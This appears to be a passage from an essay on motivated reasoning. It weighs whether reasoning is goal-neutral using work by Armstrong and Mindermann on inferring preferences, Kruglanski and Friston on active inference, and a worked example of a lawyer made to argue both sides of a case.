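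This reply fits Kahan's view that partisans protect their friends' trust, and Tetlock's finding that people move towards a listener's opinion when they know what it is. However, a student who wants approval can say the agreeable thing without believing it, so the neutral picture predicts that she would still bet on the truth in private. The debaters favoured their own side even when they could earn money for accurate answers. A defender can add that sincere people are more persuasive, so winning approval requires real belief. This may be true, but a defender who makes enough additions of this kind can explain any result.

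In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed mathematically how serious this problem is. They asked whether an observer could work out what a person wants from what she does. They described a person by a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner $d$, which contains all her skills and biases and turns a reward function into behaviour. The observer knows her behaviour $\pi$, meaning what she would do in every situation, and has to find a pair $(d, R)$ for which $d(R)=\pi$.

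There are always many such pairs. For example, we can define a reward function that simply rewards whatever she does:

$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if she does } a \text{ in situation } s\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will then reproduce her behaviour exactly, and she will appear perfectly rational. We could also suppose that she wants nothing and her planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward. Or we could reverse the sign of any reward function that fits, and reverse the planner to match.

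Suppose a student solving Wason's puzzle turns over E and 4. The natural explanation is that she wanted the right answer and made a common mistake. But her behaviour fits equally well with a wish to turn over exactly those cards, carried out perfectly. It also fits with a wish to get the answer wrong, combined with a planner that responds to this wish as most people's planners respond to the wish to be right.

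Armstrong and Mindermann argued that we can't reject the last two explanations for being more complicated, even though they seem contrived. They measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Pairs that explain the behaviour trivially are among the simplest, because the program needs little beyond the behaviour itself. The sensible pair needs a longer program because it has to describe a person's real goals and biases, and the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

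Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about how an AI system could learn what people want. If we apply their result to motivated reasoning, a defender of the goal-neutral view can always say that the person's real goal was something else, so saying it proves nothing. Critics have the same difficulty, because calling the student biased assumes that she wanted the truth, and her behaviour alone does not show that. Armstrong and Mindermann compared the problem to Hume's argument that we cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". They concluded that an observer needs some assumptions about people's goals or planning that do not come from observation. They also thought people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

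A hidden goal can be a good explanation if the defender names it in advance and says what else it predicts. For example, if people are biased because they want approval, the bias should change with the audience and disappear when there is none. Tetlock's participants fit the first prediction. The factory game is evidence against the second, because its players were biased even though they had nobody to please. The desire for approval probably explains some motivated reasoning, but not all of it.

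### Abilities that only look general

The online essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* distinguishes two ways a mind might handle many kinds of problem. It might use one method that works well on nearly all of them, or it might combine many narrow methods with some way of choosing between them or making new ones. The essay tentatively argues that the human brain works the second way. Adults with damage to a particular part of the brain can lose the ability to recognise faces but still recognise objects, and in rare cases the reverse happens. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces.

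There is also evidence for a more general ability to learn. In people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading braille. The essay itself notes that evolution has had much longer to refine perception than abstract reasoning, so face recognition may not tell us much about how people plan or argue.

A collection of narrow methods could do all of Benito's jobs, and it would meet Wentworth's definition, which doesn't specify a method. It would be neutral in aim but not in skill, because it would have good methods for some goals but not others.

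This unevenness is different from motivated reasoning. A person with narrow methods might be good at judging faces and poor at judging probabilities, whatever she hoped the answer would be. The students in the card experiments were given the same kind of problem and did better when they disliked the claim. Narrow methods therefore don't explain the bias unless one of them serves a purpose that favours one side, as Mercier and Sperber think reasoning does.

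### What earlier goals leave behind

Even a completely general search process relies on what a person has learned, and her earlier goals affected what she learned. Suppose a woman has spent ten years opposing building projects for a residents' group and then takes a job with a builder. She adopts the new goal on her first day. But she can list forty ways a new development has harmed its neighbours and hardly any ways one has helped them, so she will probably overestimate how much opposition the builder's next project deserves.

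Some of this selectivity is harmless. Anyone who learns for a purpose learns some things and not others, and a neutral reasoner would remember that her examples came from one side and allow for it. Treating them as a fair sample is a mistake, and the debaters seem to have made one like it.

So a person can be retargetable in Wentworth's sense, because a new goal is enough for her to start making new plans, even though the quality of those plans depends on what she used to want. Her present $u$ might have no effect on her present $p$, although her past goals helped shape it. Experiments that assign a goal for an hour do not measure this longer influence. The defender can fairly repeat that the search is neutral and only its inputs are slanted, but a person has no other inputs to give it.

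### Is all thinking wishful?

Kunda credited the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues with stressing the distinction between directional and accuracy goals. Kruglanski has since argued that motivation is present with both kinds of goal. People sometimes seek out information and eagerly change their minds, and at other times avoid or resist it. Psychologists often explain this as a contest between cognition and motivation. Kruglanski, Jaśko and Friston (2020) rejected that explanation in *All thinking is 'wishful' thinking*, because they think nobody can come to know anything without some motive to do so.

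They combined a theory of people's motives for knowing with active inference, an approach associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In active inference, an agent has a model of the world that includes the states it expects to be in, and it acts to make its observations match those expectations. Fisher and Hohwy (2024), in *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, illustrate this with coffee. An agent that expects to be drinking coffee notices that it isn't, and acts until it has a hot cup in its hand. Looking through the cupboards to find out where the coffee is also counts as fulfilling a wish, in this case for information.

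"Wishful" therefore has an unusually broad meaning here. Fisher and Hohwy stress that they don't mean the word as a criticism, and that an agent can "wish" for gloomy things as well as pleasant ones. In this sense the claim doesn't conflict with Hume's view, because a wish for the truth is one more goal that reason can serve. Hutmacher and colleagues likewise note that some researchers call all reasoning motivated, but that psychologists usually reserve the term for cases where a directional goal outweighs the goal of accuracy.

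But active inference still predicts ordinary bias. According to Fisher and Hohwy, agents tend to choose observations that confirm what they already expect, so we should expect as many biases as reality allows at any given time. Someone may make coffee with boiling water for years because she wrongly believes that temperature doesn't affect the taste. People discover other mistakes sooner. Expecting coffee will not produce any if there is none in the house, and a person who wrongly believes that she could be a professional athlete will find out.

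*The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* gives an example of how motivation affects what people find out. A student who thinks she did well in an exam goes to look up her grade, while a student who thinks she failed goes to get something to eat. The second student may be right to expect a bad grade, so she need not believe anything false. Her wishes have affected her beliefs only by leading her to pass up a chance to be more certain. Someone who does this often, and only when she expects bad news, will end up with a slanted picture of how she is doing.

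This theory poses a deeper difficulty for the neutral picture, because neutrality of belief assumes that $u$ and $p$ are separate. If wanting coffee consists in expecting to drink it, a new goal is itself a new expectation, and it becomes hard to ask whether goals influence beliefs.

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues that we still need to distinguish beliefs from desires to explain behaviour. Beliefs track what is probable, and an agent benefits from adjusting them to fit the world, whereas desires track what is valuable, and an agent benefits when the world comes to fit them. Someone who finds the cupboard empty should stop believing that there is coffee in it, but she has no reason to stop wanting some.

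In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) replies that the dichotomy is unnecessary, and describes desire as a layered inference that starts from the agent's overall emotional state and ends with particular ways of acting. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum point out that such theories are attractive partly because they might explain all thought and behaviour by a single process. But any theory of this kind has to allow that the empty cupboard changes one of the two states and not the other. Active inference may therefore change how we describe neutrality of belief, but we can still ask whether the state that should follow the evidence also follows the person's wishes.

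### A lawyer changes sides

These positions lead to different predictions about someone who has to switch goals. Suppose a lawyer on a training course spends a day preparing the motorcyclist's case from the file in the Texas lawsuit. The next morning the organisers ask her to argue the driver's case instead. They time her, have judges grade both cases, and pay her for an accurate estimate of what the real judge awarded.

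| | Neutral engine | Biased engine | Specialised arguer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quicker than a newcomer, because she knows the file | Slower than a neutral reasoner, because she has to go back for points she passed over | Quick, because finding reasons for a side is what her reasoning does best |
| Quality | As good as her first case, if the sides are equally strong | Thinner than her first case to begin with | About as good as her first case, and better once an opponent answers her |
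| Leftover belief | None, because her estimate never moved | Her estimate still favours the motorcyclist | Little, once she has no side to defend |

The size of the leftover belief depends on what she notices the second time. Suppose the file contains six equally strong points for each side, and each point multiplies the odds that its side should win by 1.5. A neutral reader thinks the motorcyclist has a 50% chance of deserving to win. While preparing his case, the lawyer takes in all six of his points and only three of the driver's, which leaves her with odds of $1.5^3\approx 3.4$ to 1 in his favor, or 77%. If she finds all three missing points while preparing the driver's case, and gives them their proper weight, she returns to 50%. If she finds only two, she ends at 60%. A biased reasoner can therefore become almost neutral by preparing both cases properly.

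Debaters and professional lawyers both shifted their beliefs towards their assigned sides, which counts against the neutral engine. The business students' lists and the results from debaters who had argued against their own politics give some support to the idea that a second job corrects the first. In these experiments, each person argued only one side of a question, so we don't know how quickly or how well they would have argued the other.

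The biased engine is harder to tell from the specialised arguer, because both predict that the lawyer will find flaws in the motorcyclist's case once it belongs to her opponent. A better test would ask her to work out something she will never have to justify to anyone, such as whether she can finish reading the file by Friday when she badly wants the weekend free. A biased engine would lean towards yes. On the argumentative theory, she should be biased only if she is preparing to defend her answer. The factory game is the closest existing experiment to this test, and its players did lean towards what they hoped for. Mercier and Sperber could reply that watching items on a conveyor belt involves no reasons, so the test would need a question that people can answer only by considering reasons.
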